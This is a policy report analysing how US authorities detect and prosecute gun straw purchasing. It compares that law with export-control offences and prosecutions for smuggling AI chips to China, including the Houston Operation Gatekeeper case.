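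### Reports of multiple sales

Trafficking rings need more than one gun, so federal law requires dealers to report certain bulk purchases. ATF's *Reporting Multiple Firearms Sales or Other Dispositions* sets out two rules for these reports.

Nationwide, a dealer who sells two or more handguns to the same buyer, together or within five consecutive business days, must report the sales to ATF by the close of business that day. The dealer must also send a copy of the report to a designated local or state law enforcement official.

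The rifle rule applies only in Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas, the states that border Mexico. It has the same two-gun, five-day threshold but covers only semi-automatic rifles that take a detachable magazine and have a calibre above .22. When it began in 2011, it applied to ordinary dealers and pawnbrokers. Licensed manufacturers, which may also sell to the public, were exempt until ATF extended the rule to them and to importers in October 2024. By then the number of active manufacturer's licences had grown by 269 per cent. ATF does not attribute that growth to the exemption, and new manufacturing methods may explain much of it. But before the extension, a border-state shop with a manufacturer's licence could lawfully have sold rifles in bulk without reporting them.

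These reports are useful because they reach ATF before anyone has committed a crime with the guns. However, ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*, from the fourth volume of the national assessment, found that slightly under 10 per cent of the guns it traced to a buyer in 2022 and 2023 came from a reported multiple sale. To tell from this figure whether bulk purchases are riskier than others, we would also need to know the share of all guns bought this way. Earlier research suggests they are riskier. *Predicting Short Time-to-Crime Guns* (Laqueur, Smirniotis and McCort, 2024) cites a finding that several purchases within a day are a strong sign of a future crime gun.

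A careful straw purchaser can easily stay under the threshold by waiting a week between pistols or buying one from each of three shops, since each dealer reports only its own sales.

### Following the serial number

Most detection starts when police recover a gun and send its make, model and serial number to ATF's National Tracing Center. The United States has no central register of gun owners, so the centre's staff trace the gun through the companies that handled it. The manufacturer or importer identifies the wholesaler or dealer it supplied, and so on down to the shop, which finds the buyer's name in its sales log and on the stored Form 4473.

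A dealer that goes out of business must send its records to ATF within 30 days, and the tracing centre used such records to complete 46 per cent of traces in 2022 and 2023. It received 654,064 trace requests in 2023 alone. Of the guns that police recovered in the United States that year, it traced 80 per cent to a buyer, up from 75 per cent in 2017.

A trace normally ends with the first person who bought the gun from a shop, who often isn't the person police found with it. For guns that ATF traced to a buyer in 2022 and 2023, the buyer and possessor were the same person in 13 per cent of cases and different people in 56 per cent. In the rest, police had no known possessor, often because they had simply found the gun. Where there was a known possessor, about four in five were not the buyer. Straw purchasing would produce this pattern, but so would theft and ordinary second-hand sales.

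### One trace, from recovery to charge

On 14 February 2024, gunfire at the Kansas City Chiefs' Super Bowl parade killed a woman and wounded nearly two dozen others. Police recovered several guns, including a Stag Arms .300-calibre pistol. Federal charges followed a month later, according to *A majority of crime scene guns are obtained illegally*, an Associated Press report in the Christian Science Monitor.

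Tracing such a pistol starts with its serial number. Stag Arms can look up which wholesaler or dealer received it, and the last business in the chain can produce the form with the buyer's name. Prosecutors said a man had bought this one at a gun show in November. Licensed dealers have to complete the same form at gun shows as in a shop. If a private individual had sold it, the trace would have ended with whoever first bought the pistol new.

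The name and date gave investigators a strong lead, because the pistol had gone from the gun show to a shooting in about three months. But they did not prove a crime, since the buyer might have lost the pistol, or changed his mind and sold it. Prosecutors still had to show that he was buying for someone else when he bought it. They alleged that he had given the pistol to another man who was too young to buy one himself. They also charged a third man, who they said had bought another of the guns at the scene from a shop and trafficked many more. They did not accuse any of the three of firing a shot.

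### Time-to-crime

The three months between the gun show and the parade are an example of what ATF calls time-to-crime, the interval between a gun's last known sale by a licensed business and its recovery by police. ATF treats an interval of less than three years as a possible sign of trafficking, and researchers consider less than one year a very strong sign. Someone who buys a pistol for himself typically keeps it for years, while a straw purchaser gives it straight to someone more likely to commit a crime.

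Among crime guns that police recovered and ATF traced to a buyer, the share with a time-to-crime of less than three years rose from 42 per cent in 2019 to 54 per cent in 2021, then fell to 49 per cent in 2023. The share with a time-to-crime of less than one year rose from 20 to 32 per cent between 2019 and 2021, then returned to 20. The Christian Science Monitor's report presented the increase in the three-year share to 2021 as evidence that straw purchasing was getting worse, which may be true. But Americans also bought far more guns during the pandemic. ATF's minimum estimate of sales by licensed businesses rose from 12.4 million in 2019 to 20.5 million in 2020, so more of the guns available to criminals by any route were new.

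A better test is to compare the age of crime guns with the age of guns generally. ATF argues that if most crime guns were stolen, the two should look alike, because thieves take guns without knowing how old they are. But they look very different. Guns sold in 2022 made up 6.7 per cent of all the guns sold over the previous twenty years and 22 per cent of the traced crime guns from that period that police recovered in 2023. New guns were therefore about 3.3 times as common among crime guns as their sales would suggest. (ATF calls this over-representation of almost 328 per cent, but the excess is really 228 per cent.)

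This is good evidence that many criminals get guns from recent buyers, but it does not show that those buyers were straw purchasers. An unlicensed dealer who buys new pistols to resell would produce the same pattern, and so would someone who buys a pistol and commits a robbery with it himself.

Time-to-crime is also a weaker sign that an individual gun was trafficked than it might seem. According to ATF, nearly 25 per cent of all crime guns traced between 2017 and 2021 had a time-to-crime of less than a year, and 46 per cent had one of three years or less. Among guns that agents recovered in trafficking investigations from those years, the shares were 39 and 58 per cent, according to ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Investigations Updates and New Analysis*. Trafficked guns did surface faster, but more than four in ten took over three years, while nearly half of all traced guns surfaced within that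 time. Guns that crossed state lines also took longer to surface, with a median time-to-crime of four years in 2022 and 2023, against 2.1 years for guns that stayed in the same state.

### From a name to an investigation

Three guns traced to the same buyer are much harder to explain than one quickly recovered gun, which may be bad luck for an honest buyer. ATF agents look for such patterns by searching past traces alongside multiple-sale reports and ballistic evidence. Since 2019 every ATF field division has had a fully staffed Crime Gun Intelligence Center to do this work with local police. Referrals from these centres helped start 13 per cent of trafficking investigations in 2017 and 33 per cent in 2021. Agents' own reviews of trace records helped start another 18 per cent from 2017 to 2021.

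Over the same years, the share of investigations that began with a confidential informant fell from 15 to 6 per cent. Unlike a trace, an informant can reveal a planned purchase before anyone gets hurt. An informant or undercover agent can also buy guns from a suspected trafficker and record what he says about where they came from, which is evidence a serial number can't supply.

Agents identified straw purchasing in 39.5 per cent of the cases where they knew how the guns had reached the illegal market. Unlicensed dealing was slightly more common in these figures, at 40.7 per cent, although Giffords calls straw purchasing the most common channel. The straw-purchasing cases averaged 11 guns each. Women made up only 16 per cent of the traffickers agents identified, but 72 per cent of those women were straw purchasers. In about a quarter of the straw-purchasing cases for which agents had the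 information, someone had used one of the guns in a shooting.

Corrupt dealers no longer seem to be the largest single source of guns on the illegal market, although Giffords states that they are. They accounted for almost 9 per cent of the investigations in ATF's 2000 study and under 2 per cent in the newer one, which attributes about 7,800 guns to them and 37,700 to straw purchasers. ATF suggests better screening of licence applicants and successful prosecutions as possible reasons for the decline. The share may also have fallen because agents investigated fewer dealers.

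### What tracing misses

Because private sellers don't have to keep records, agents may have no way to disprove a buyer's claim that he sold the pistol to a stranger at a flea market. He can also say it was stolen, since no federal law requires private owners to report a theft. Some states close these gaps. California, for instance, requires nearly all private sales to go through a licensed dealer and requires owners to report thefts.

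About 77,000 of the 97,000 items that police recovered in ATF's trafficking investigations could not go through a trace. Many were homemade guns, which often have no serial number, and others were silencers or devices that convert guns to automatic fire.

Police also don't trace every crime gun. Laqueur and colleagues count twelve states that require them to. ATF's *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms* warns that the guns police submit for tracing are not a random sample, so national percentages partly depend on which police forces take part.

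Since 2003, Congress has attached conditions to the Justice Department's funding, known as the Tiahrt Amendments, that restrict what ATF may do with trace data. ATF can release only aggregate figures to researchers, people suing gun dealers and the public. Giffords argues that these conditions have seriously impeded tracing. In an older statement, ATF disputed part of this, saying that police may share their trace results with other forces and that ATF may analyse trends across jurisdictions and pass on leads. The restrictions seem to have harmed research more than individual investigations. Outside researchers have largely been unable to study national trace data since the early 2000s, which is why much of the evidence comes from California.

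The most serious limitation of tracing is that it only starts once police have the gun, which is usually after a crime. For pistols that ATF could link to a shooting through ballistic evidence, the median time from sale to first shooting was 851 days, and the median time from sale to recovery was 1,089 days. By that measure, a pistol circulates for about eight months after its first known shooting before a trace can begin.

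### Predicting which sales will go wrong

Laqueur and colleagues tested whether a computer model could identify risky purchases at the time of sale. They matched 7.8 million California gun transactions from 2010 to 2020 with police records of recovered crime guns. Police had recovered 15,945 of the guns, or 0.2 per cent, within a year of the transaction. The researchers trained the model on 70 per cent of the records, using 81 facts about the buyer, gun, dealer and neighbourhood, and tested it on the rest.

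At its standard setting, the model flagged 63 per cent of the guns that police recovered within a year, and wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the others. Nearly all the flags are false because police recover so few guns within a year. Out of 100,000 sales, about 204 would lead to a recovery in that time, and the model would flag about 129 of them. It would also flag some 12,000 of the other sales, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct.

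The model did much better on the 47 test transactions it scored highest, 35 of which led to a recovery within a year. That accuracy would justify a phone call during California's ten-day waiting period, but those 35 were less than 1 per cent of the quick recoveries in the test data.

Some of the patterns fit straw purchasing. Buyers of quickly recovered guns were younger than other buyers (34 on average, compared with 44) and more often women (16 per cent, compared with 9). The buyer's race was among the strongest predictors, which would make the model hard to defend as a policing tool, particularly since police decide whom to search for guns. Leaving race out barely reduced the model's accuracy, but other variables, such as the buyer's neighbourhood, may partly indicate race.

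*Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery* (Robinson, McCort et al., 2024) followed about seven million California guns from sale to recovery. Police were more likely to recover a gun if its dealer had a high proportion of failed background checks or had often sold guns that became crime guns. ATF could use such figures to choose which dealers to inspect, which seems fairer and more practical than scoring individual customers.

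Neither study measures straw purchasing directly. Both measure whether police recover a gun, and recovered guns include stolen ones and ones that buyers misused themselves. Theft probably accounts for a small share of recoveries. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California*, by some of the same researchers, found that owners had reported 6 to 8 per cent of the state's recovered crime guns stolen.

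### Stings, lawsuits and letters

The most encouraging evidence on prevention comes from stings and lawsuits against gun dealers. In the late 1990s, undercover officers in Chicago, Detroit and Gary, Indiana, staged obvious straw purchases in gun shops, and the cities then sued dealers who had gone along with them. *Effects of police stings of gun dealers on the supply of new guns to criminals* (Webster, Zeoli et al., 2006) compared recoveries of recently sold guns before and after the stings, using cities without stings as a control. The supply of new guns to criminals fell abruptly in Chicago, by nearly half, and more gradually in Detroit, but showed no clear change in Gary.

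In 2006, New York City sent private investigators to stage straw purchases in other states and sued 27 gun dealers. Most settled and accepted outside supervision of their sales. Webster and Vernick later estimated that the chance of a gun from these dealers turning up in a New York crime fell by about 84 per cent.

The New York result shows that dealers can change what they sell and to whom. It does not show that criminals in New York had fewer guns, because straw purchasers could have gone to other shops. The Chicago study is better evidence on this point because it counted new crime guns from all dealers. But criminals may still have switched to older guns, and three cities are a small sample.

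Warning the buyers has had less success. In a Los Angeles experiment by Ridgeway and colleagues, people who started a gun purchase on odd-numbered days got a letter during the waiting period saying that law enforcement had a record of the purchase and that they should properly record any later transfer. CEBCP's *Individuals*, a catalogue of policing research from George Mason University, rates the study as very rigorous and finds no evidence of an effect. Laqueur and colleagues note that people who got the letter were just as likely to collect their guns but more likely to report them stolen later. The letter may have made honest owners more conscientious, but it may also have prompted straw purchasers to report a theft to explain why they no longer had the gun.

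### How rarely buyers face charges for lying

People who fail a background check have often lied on Form 4473. The government already has their names and signatures, but prosecutors rarely charge them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Few Individuals Denied Firearms Purchases Are Prosecuted* (2018) that federal checks led to about 112,000 refusals in fiscal year 2017. ATF sent about 12,700 of these to its field offices for investigation, and by June 2018 federal prosecutors had brought charges in 12 of those cases.

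Straw purchasers pass the background check. The case against them is harder to prove than one against a buyer who lied about a criminal record, because it depends on a private arrangement with someone else. If prosecutors seldom pursue the easier cases, a person whose only offence is one false answer for a friend probably faces little risk of prosecution unless the gun turns up at a crime.

ATF's trafficking investigations got further, with agents referring at least one person for prosecution in 35 per cent of them, 5,826 people in total. About three quarters of those people were indicted, and courts convicted 92 per cent of those indicted. Most of the cases that did not end in conviction therefore stopped before reaching a prosecutor. Agents identified a trafficker in 80 per cent of investigations but an end user in only 45 per cent, and without an end user it is hard to show that a buyer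 was acting for someone else. These investigations all began before Congress created the new offences in 2022.

### Operation Fast and Furious

Straw purchasers are easy to replace, so investigators are tempted to leave them alone and see where the guns go. ATF's Phoenix office did this on a large scale from late 2009 to January 2011, in Operation Fast and Furious. A ring of straw purchasers was buying rifles in Arizona for a Mexican drug cartel. Agents wanted to catch the organisers, and prosecutors doubted they could convict the buyers on the evidence they had.

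Detection worked well in ATF's Operation Fast and Furious. Gun dealers told ATF about large cash purchases, sometimes while they were happening, and agents soon knew who many of the buyers were. But the agents generally did not arrest the buyers or seize the guns. The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of ATF's Operation Fast and Furious and Related Matters* (2012) found that the suspects had bought about 2,000 guns for around $1.5 million, and that agents had seized only about 100 of them.

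In December 2010, gunmen killed a Border Patrol agent, Brian Terry, in the Arizona desert. Officers found two rifles at the scene and quickly traced them to Jaime Avila, who had bought them that January at a shop near Phoenix. ATF had identified Avila as a suspected straw purchaser before he bought them. Ballistic tests could not establish whether either rifle had fired the fatal shot.

The plan depended on learning where the guns went, but agents had no reliable way to follow a rifle once a buyer had handed it over. They mostly had to wait for police in Mexico or the United States to recover it and request a trace, usually after a crime. The 2022 Act's rule against letting guns reach cartel agents without continuous monitoring is aimed at this kind of operation. Agents who suspect a straw purchaser still have to decide when to step in, because they may lose the gun if they wait but may never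 find out who sent her if they arrest her at the shop.

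## What export law says about buying chips for someone else

US export law has no offence called straw purchasing. The Justice Department borrowed the term from gun law to describe how smugglers got AI chips, but had to charge them with other offences. Buying chips for a customer who isn't allowed to have them can still be a crime at the moment of purchase, because export law punishes nearly every step towards an illegal export.

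### Offences that cover the purchase

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its *Penalties* section, 50 U.S.C. § 4819, makes it unlawful to violate the EAR, to attempt or conspire to do so, or to cause someone else's violation. The section then lists specific acts, and BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* repeats most of them at 15 C.F.R. § 764.2.

Paragraph (e) of § 764.2 comes closest to a straw-purchase offence. It forbids anyone to buy, store, conceal, sell, transport or finance an item subject to the EAR while knowing that someone intends to break the export rules with it. Nearly all goods inside the United States are subject to the EAR, including a server in a Dallas warehouse. So a person who buys that server for a customer in Shenzhen, knowing that nobody has a licence to send it there, violates paragraph (e) even without shipping it.

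BIS also states this rule as General Prohibition Ten, the last of the EAR's general prohibitions. It applies both before and after an illegal export, so a company violates it by buying, using or repairing servers in Shanghai that it knows were smuggled there. BIS's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported*, a provision about old shipments to Libya, confirms that the prohibition also binds people outside the United States. General Prohibition Ten therefore covers both the straw purchaser and the recipient, whom gun law covers in separate sections.

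Other paragraphs apply to people who never handle the goods. A broker who arranges an illegal export is liable for aiding or causing it. Paragraph (h) forbids any action taken with intent to evade the rules, which seems broad enough to cover registering a company to hide a Chinese buyer.

Paragraph (g), on false statements, covers only lies told to BIS or another federal agency, directly or through someone else, which leaves a gap for straw purchases. If a customer lies to an exporter, and the exporter innocently repeats the lie in a licence application, the customer has violated the paragraph. But if the customer lies to a reseller about a sale within Texas, the lie normally reaches no agency, because a domestic sale involves no export paperwork. Under gun law, by contrast, the girlfriend in the earlier example commits a crime simply by lying to the shop.

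Prosecutors might try to fill this gap with wire fraud charges. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that tricking someone into a deal can be fraud even if the fraudster does not intend the victim to lose money. A reseller deceived into selling to a smuggler it would have refused could be such a victim, though the real harm in these cases is to national security.

Several general criminal statutes also apply:

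- **Smuggling, 18 U.S.C. § 554.** This covers sending goods out of the country illegally. It also covers buying, selling or hiding them beforehand, if the person knows that they are for illegal export. The maximum sentence is ten years.
- **False export filings, 13 U.S.C. § 305.** Exporters generally have to file shipment details electronically before the goods leave. Knowingly filing false ones carries up to five years.
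- **Conspiracy, 18 U.S.C. § 371.** An agreement to commit any federal crime carries up to five years, once someone has taken a step to carry it out. The export statute has its own conspiracy offence, with a maximum of 20.
- **Money laundering, 18 U.S.C. § 1956.** Sending money into or out of the country to promote smuggling carries up to 20 years, even if the money came from an honest business.

Prosecutors combined some of these charges in the case the Justice Department announced in December 2025. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), one businessman was charged with conspiring to violate the export-control statute and another with conspiring to smuggle goods. A third man and his Texas company had earlier pleaded guilty to smuggling.

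### What the buyer has to know

The EAR define "knowledge" more broadly than ordinary English does. Knowledge of a circumstance includes both "positive knowledge that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur" and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer that awareness if someone consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning more.

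The high-probability wording is meant to cover wilful blindness and has been in the EAR since 1996, according to NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the main US law against bribing foreign officials, has had the same wording since 1988. There it applies to companies that pay an agent and deliberately avoid asking how he wins contracts. A chip reseller who deliberately avoids asking why a two-month-old company needs $10 million of servers is in a similar position.

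The EAR definition treats "reason to know" and "reason to believe" as variants of "knowledge", so both require the person to be at least aware that the fact in question is highly probable, even though people can ordinarily have reason to believe something without believing it. "Reasonable cause to believe", in the gun offences, depends instead on what a reasonable person would have concluded. A sincere but very gullible buyer could therefore be guilty under the gun standard and lack knowledge under the EAR. BIS (2004) proposed adding a reasonable-person standard to the EAR definition, among other changes, but the old wording is still in force.

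A criminal conviction under § 4819 requires wilfulness, which the section does not define. The Supreme Court's best-known explanation of the word is in *Bryan v. United States* (1998). Sillasse Bryan used straw purchasers to buy pistols in Ohio and resold them in Brooklyn without a dealer's licence. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew about the licensing requirement. Appeals courts have generally read "wilfully" the same way in export and sanctions cases.

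Knowledge is thus mainly about the facts, while wilfulness is about whether the person believes those facts make his conduct illegal. If a man in Houston knows that the servers he is buying will go to Shenzhen but honestly believes that anyone may send computers there, he has knowledge but is not acting wilfully, so he should not be convicted under § 4819. If he has put false labels on the crates, a jury will probably not believe that he thought the shipment was legal.

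The civil penalty provision mentions no mental state, so BIS can fine a company that exports a chip without the necessary licence, even by honest mistake. The maximum fine for each violation is $300,000, before adjustments for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $10 million shipment that is $20 million, compared with a maximum criminal fine of $1 million under § 4819. BIS may also ban the company from exporting. A company can expect some leniency if it reports its own violation before the government learns of it, and a harsher penalty if it finds a significant violation and decides not to report it.

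Liability without knowledge mostly affects exporters, not a reseller who sells servers within Texas. To penalise that reseller under paragraph (e), BIS would have to prove knowledge that an illegal export was coming, so a careless reseller who suspected nothing would probably not be penalised.

### The gun and export offences compared

The table compares the two gun offences Congress created in 2022 with the two export offences prosecutors are most likely to use against a straw purchaser of chips.

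| | Straw purchasing of guns (§ 932) | Gun trafficking (§ 933) | Export Control Reform Act (§ 4819) | Smuggling (§ 554) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act punished | Buying a gun for a barred person or for criminal use | Supplying a gun to someone whose possession or use of it would be a felony, or receiving one on the same terms | Any violation of the EAR, including buying or storing goods for an illegal export | Illegal export, or buying, selling or hiding goods beforehand |
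| When the offence is complete | At the purchase, or on agreeing to make it | At the handover, or on an attempt or agreement | At the purchase, or on an attempt or agreement | At the purchase, or on an attempted export |
| Mental state | Knowledge of the recipient's status or plans, or reasonable cause to believe | Knowledge that it would be a felony, or reasonable cause to believe | Wilfulness | Knowledge that the goods are for illegal export |
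| False statement needed? | No | No | No | No |
| Reach abroad | Needs a link to interstate or foreign commerce | Same | Goods subject to the EAR, anywhere | Goods leaving the United States |
| Maximum prison sentence | 15 years, or 25 in some cases | 15 years | 20 years | 10 years |
| Forfeiture on conviction | Proceeds and property used in the crime | Same | Same, plus the goods | Proceeds |

On paper, the export offences are at least as strong as the gun offences. They apply as early as § 932 does, and § 4819 has a higher ordinary maximum sentence. Forfeiture of the goods is also a heavier penalty for chips than for guns, because twenty seized servers may be worth $10 million. The main advantage of the gun offences for prosecutors is that they require proof of a lower mental state.

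### A warehouse in Houston

Export offences can apply before anything leaves the country. Suppose a Chinese AI company wants twenty B300 servers and recruits a man in Houston to buy them.

1. **They agree on the plan, and he registers a company.** If both know that the export would be illegal, the agreement is already a conspiracy under § 4819. Registering the company is also enough of a step to support a general conspiracy charge.
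2. **The customer wires him $10 million from Hong Kong.** The transfer can be money laundering, because its purpose is to promote smuggling. It does not matter that the customer earned the money legally.
3. **He tells a reseller that the servers are for a data centre in Houston.** He signs a statement to that effect. This is probably not a false statement under export law, because no federal agency receives it, but it is useful evidence that he had something to hide.
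4. **He pays and takes delivery.** He has now bought goods that he knows are for illegal export. Prosecutors can charge him under § 4819, through paragraph (e), and under the smuggling statute.
5. **He peels off the Nvidia labels and repacks the servers.** Concealing the goods violates the same two provisions and is strong evidence of wilfulness.
6. **He files an export declaration for ordinary computer parts.** He has now made a false statement to the government, and he has probably attempted an illegal export, if he had not done so already.
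7. **The servers leave the country.** The unlicensed export is complete.

If agents enter the warehouse while he is changing the labels, they can arrest him for conspiracy, money laundering, and buying and concealing the servers, even though it is too early to charge him with a false filing or a completed export.

Proving the earlier steps is harder. Until the Houston buyer starts on the labels, an outsider sees only an American company buying computers. Investigators would need messages, payment records or a witness to show where the servers were going. Prosecutors in the gun case can start with the false statement on the form the girlfriend signed, but the buyer has made no statement to the government.

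Agents who wait for better evidence risk losing the servers, as ATF lost most of the rifles in Operation Fast and Furious. They can reduce the risk by seizing the servers at the airport, since an attempt is enough for a conviction. Section 4820 also allows the Commerce Department to set up companies for undercover investigations. Agents could run a server reseller and record the buyer explaining what he wants, without handing over a working chip.

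The case would be different if the man had really meant to build a data centre and had found a Chinese buyer only after running out of money. The purchase would have been innocent, and his first crime would probably be agreeing to export the servers. A dishonest buyer could claim this happened, so evidence from before the purchase is especially valuable.

### Who is liable after a resale

AI chips may change hands several times before anyone breaks the law. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them. The companies may not "self-blind" by avoiding information, and they must inquire when they see warning signs.

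Each company in the chain is therefore liable mainly for its own conduct and for what it knew. If a distributor sells to a reseller with a good record, and the reseller sells to the Houston front company, the distributor is probably safe. The reseller is safe if nothing about the sale looked suspicious. The front company is liable, but it may have no assets besides the servers, and its owner may have left the country.

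Foreign resellers are liable too, even if they have never done business in the United States. BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign company without the Justice Department. To imprison a foreign smuggler, the Justice Department has to indict him and then take him into custody, usually by extraditing him or arresting him when he travels.

An order denying export privileges can hurt a foreign reseller more than a fine it may never pay, because the order can cut it off from American goods. That loss would badly hurt an established distributor, but it would barely affect a front company set up for one shipment, whose owner can register another. After a conviction, BIS can extend a ban of up to ten years to related people and companies, but it first has to discover the connection.

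### Five countries and the American exception

BIS's rule of 19 November 2026 is aimed partly at diversion through Southeast Asia. Morrison Foerster notes that its new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also covers transfers within those countries. Within Malaysia, for example, a reseller in Penang may need a licence to sell to a data centre in Johor. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries.

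Sellers already needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. But the seller had to realise that the customer was Chinese, and a front company with a Malaysian owner on paper could hide this. Now the seller needs a licence even for a customer that really is Malaysian, which gives BIS a chance to investigate before the chips are shipped. This review is somewhat like the background check on a gun buyer.

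Excluding customers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent saves BIS from having to process a great many applications from American cloud firms, which run large data centres in the region. But it also makes a false American identity much more valuable to smugglers, who now need a company in Malaysia that looks American rather than just one that does not look Chinese.

Registering a company in Delaware is cheap, but it should not be enough to qualify for the exclusion, which depends on where the headquarters is. A smuggler could still rent an office in California, appoint an American director and present the Malaysian company as a subsidiary. The seller would have to work out whether the Californian parent really controlled the Malaysian company.

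The reports that exporters must file to use the exclusion may help prosecutors with the gap in the false-statement rules. If a customer falsely tells an exporter that its parent is in California, and the exporter repeats this in a report to BIS, the customer has made a false statement to the government through the exporter. The report would work a little like Form 4473. It wouldn't help with the Houston buyer, because a sale inside the United States still requires no report. If Malaysia becomes harder to use, smugglers may turn to more buyers like him. After the December 2025 arrests, the law firm Arnold & Porter was already advising companies to identify the end user of AI chips even in sales to American customers.

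BIS also wants foreign governments to do more. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, stricter licensing and other measures. Singapore responded on 16 November that it does not "condone companies using their association with Singapore" to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). It said it was discussing the details with US authorities.

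### The suspended ownership rule

In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, also known as the 50 per cent rule, to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. The rule extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms.

The rule is not in force. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after it had been in effect for about six weeks. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will return the following day.

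The reasons for the suspension seem to be mostly diplomatic. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the two countries. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China made a matching concession on 9 November, suspending its export restrictions on 16 American entities for another two months. China said this implemented what the two sides had agreed in their latest talks.

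The suspension matters less for AI chips than for most other goods, because a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence for advanced chips anyway. The ownership rule would still matter where it is unclear whether a company's ultimate parent is Chinese. Suppose a listed Chinese firm and a Japanese family each own half of a data-centre company headquartered in Tokyo. It is debatable whether the Chinese firm is the ultimate parent, but the 50 per cent rule would restrict the company either way.

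Even if the rule were in force, it would do little to stop straw purchasers, because it is based on share ownership. A smuggler can have a friend hold the shares, or give instructions by phone to a company with no ownership link to China. The rule would mainly help sellers handle listed companies that expand openly through subsidiaries.

### Would a separate offence help?

Congress could copy § 932 for AI chips, making it a crime to buy controlled chips for someone else with reasonable cause to believe that the chips would be exported illegally. Supporters could argue that such a law would let agents step in earlier, cover buyers who ignore obvious warning signs, and make it clearer to the public what is illegal.

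The argument about timing is weak because paragraph (e) and the smuggling statute already apply at the purchase, and conspiracy applies before it. A version of § 764.2 of the EAR that BIS published in 2013 also included an offence of "possession with intent to export illegally", which the current version omits. Restoring it would add little, because storing or concealing chips for an illegal export is already a violation.

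The stronger argument concerns what prosecutors must prove. Suppose an acquaintance offers a small-business owner $50,000 to order servers in her company's name and forward them to a warehouse in Los Angeles. He tells her not to mention him to the reseller. She finds this odd but asks no questions, and she has never heard of export controls on chips. To convict her under § 4819, prosecutors would have to show she knew her conduct was unlawful. Under a version of § 932 for chips, they could instead argue that any reasonable person would have suspected smuggling.

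This lower standard would make it easier to charge the people at the bottom of a smuggling ring and persuade them to testify against the organisers. It would also put honest resellers at risk of prison, since they buy for other people every day and can't easily tell which customers are eligible. Anything odd about an order looks more obvious after the chips turn up in Shenzhen than it did when the reseller received the order.

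Some resellers would respond by checking their customers properly. Others might refuse any customer with a Chinese name, which would be unfair and would do little to stop a smuggler who can hire a buyer without one. BIS can already fine a reseller who ignores a high probability of diversion, and the fine can be twice the value of the sale. A fine seems more suitable than prison for a company that was careless rather than criminal.

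Congress could limit the offence to buyers who conceal the real recipient from the seller. That would protect most honest resellers, but some may hide a customer's name to stop their supplier from selling to that customer directly. The law could let those resellers give the name to BIS instead.

The argument about notice supports a declaration more than a new offence. If buyers had to state who would receive the chips and sign a warning that unlicensed exports are a crime, few could later claim they did not know. The small-business owner would have to either name her acquaintance or lie in writing. Signed declarations would make wilfulness easier to prove under the existing statute.

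The lie itself would be a crime only if Congress covered false statements to private sellers, as the Gun Control Act did in 1968, or if the buyer's answers went to BIS. Copying the 1968 rule seems better than copying § 932, because it would fill a gap in domestic sales and punish a buyer for a deliberate lie instead of a failure to be suspicious enough.

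## Front companies and straw buyers in the chip smuggling prosecutions

A law against lying to chip sellers would help only if smugglers get chips by lying to sellers. Prosecutors say smugglers got chips this way in Houston and tried to in Atlanta. In three other cases, they accuse people on the selling side: a supplier in Alabama, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and a manager at Nvidia.

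Most of the conduct described here is still only alleged. A federal case often begins with a criminal complaint, in which an agent swears to enough facts to justify an arrest. A grand jury, which normally hears only the prosecution's side, may then issue an indictment, the formal charge. Neither establishes guilt, which requires a guilty plea or a conviction at trial. Headlines tend to present charges as fact. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), for instance, announced charges that no court had yet tested. Two of the men discussed here, Alan Hao Hsu and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, have admitted guilt, as has Hsu's company.

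### A buyer in Houston

Hsu's case is the closest to a straw purchase at a gun shop. He and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The Department of Justice made the case public two months later under the name Operation Gatekeeper. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped fund the scheme.

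Two BIS special agents described the purchases in sworn statements, O'Neill in the *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Fanyue Gong and Fox in the *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Benlin Yuan. Both agents call the buyer only "Houston Company-1", but the dates and chips match Hao Global's. Houston Company-1 bought at least $60 million of chips from a large American technology company. A Hong Kong logistics firm sent it at least $1.5 million directly, and other Chinese companies sent money, some of it through front companies. The chips passed through places such as Singapore and Malaysia before ending up in mainland China and Hong Kong.

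Both agents allege that the network named false customers, in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand, but neither says what Hsu told the seller. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Abramski*, Hsu's customers in China would be the real buyers, because they paid and were meant to end up with the goods. But none of the charges the department announced is for lying to a seller, which is consistent with the gap in export law for domestic sales.

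The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and Hao Global faced a penalty of up to twice the gross gain from the offence.

### The New Jersey warehouse

Agents found many of the network's chips through a warehouse. On 10 May 2025, a representative of an American logistics company told them that 14 pallets were in its New Jersey warehouse and another 26 were on the way. The American company worked for a Chinese logistics firm and had already handled chips that Hsu's company bought. The orders listed the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents. Before each shipment moved on, the Chinese firm sent "engineers" to test and inspect it.

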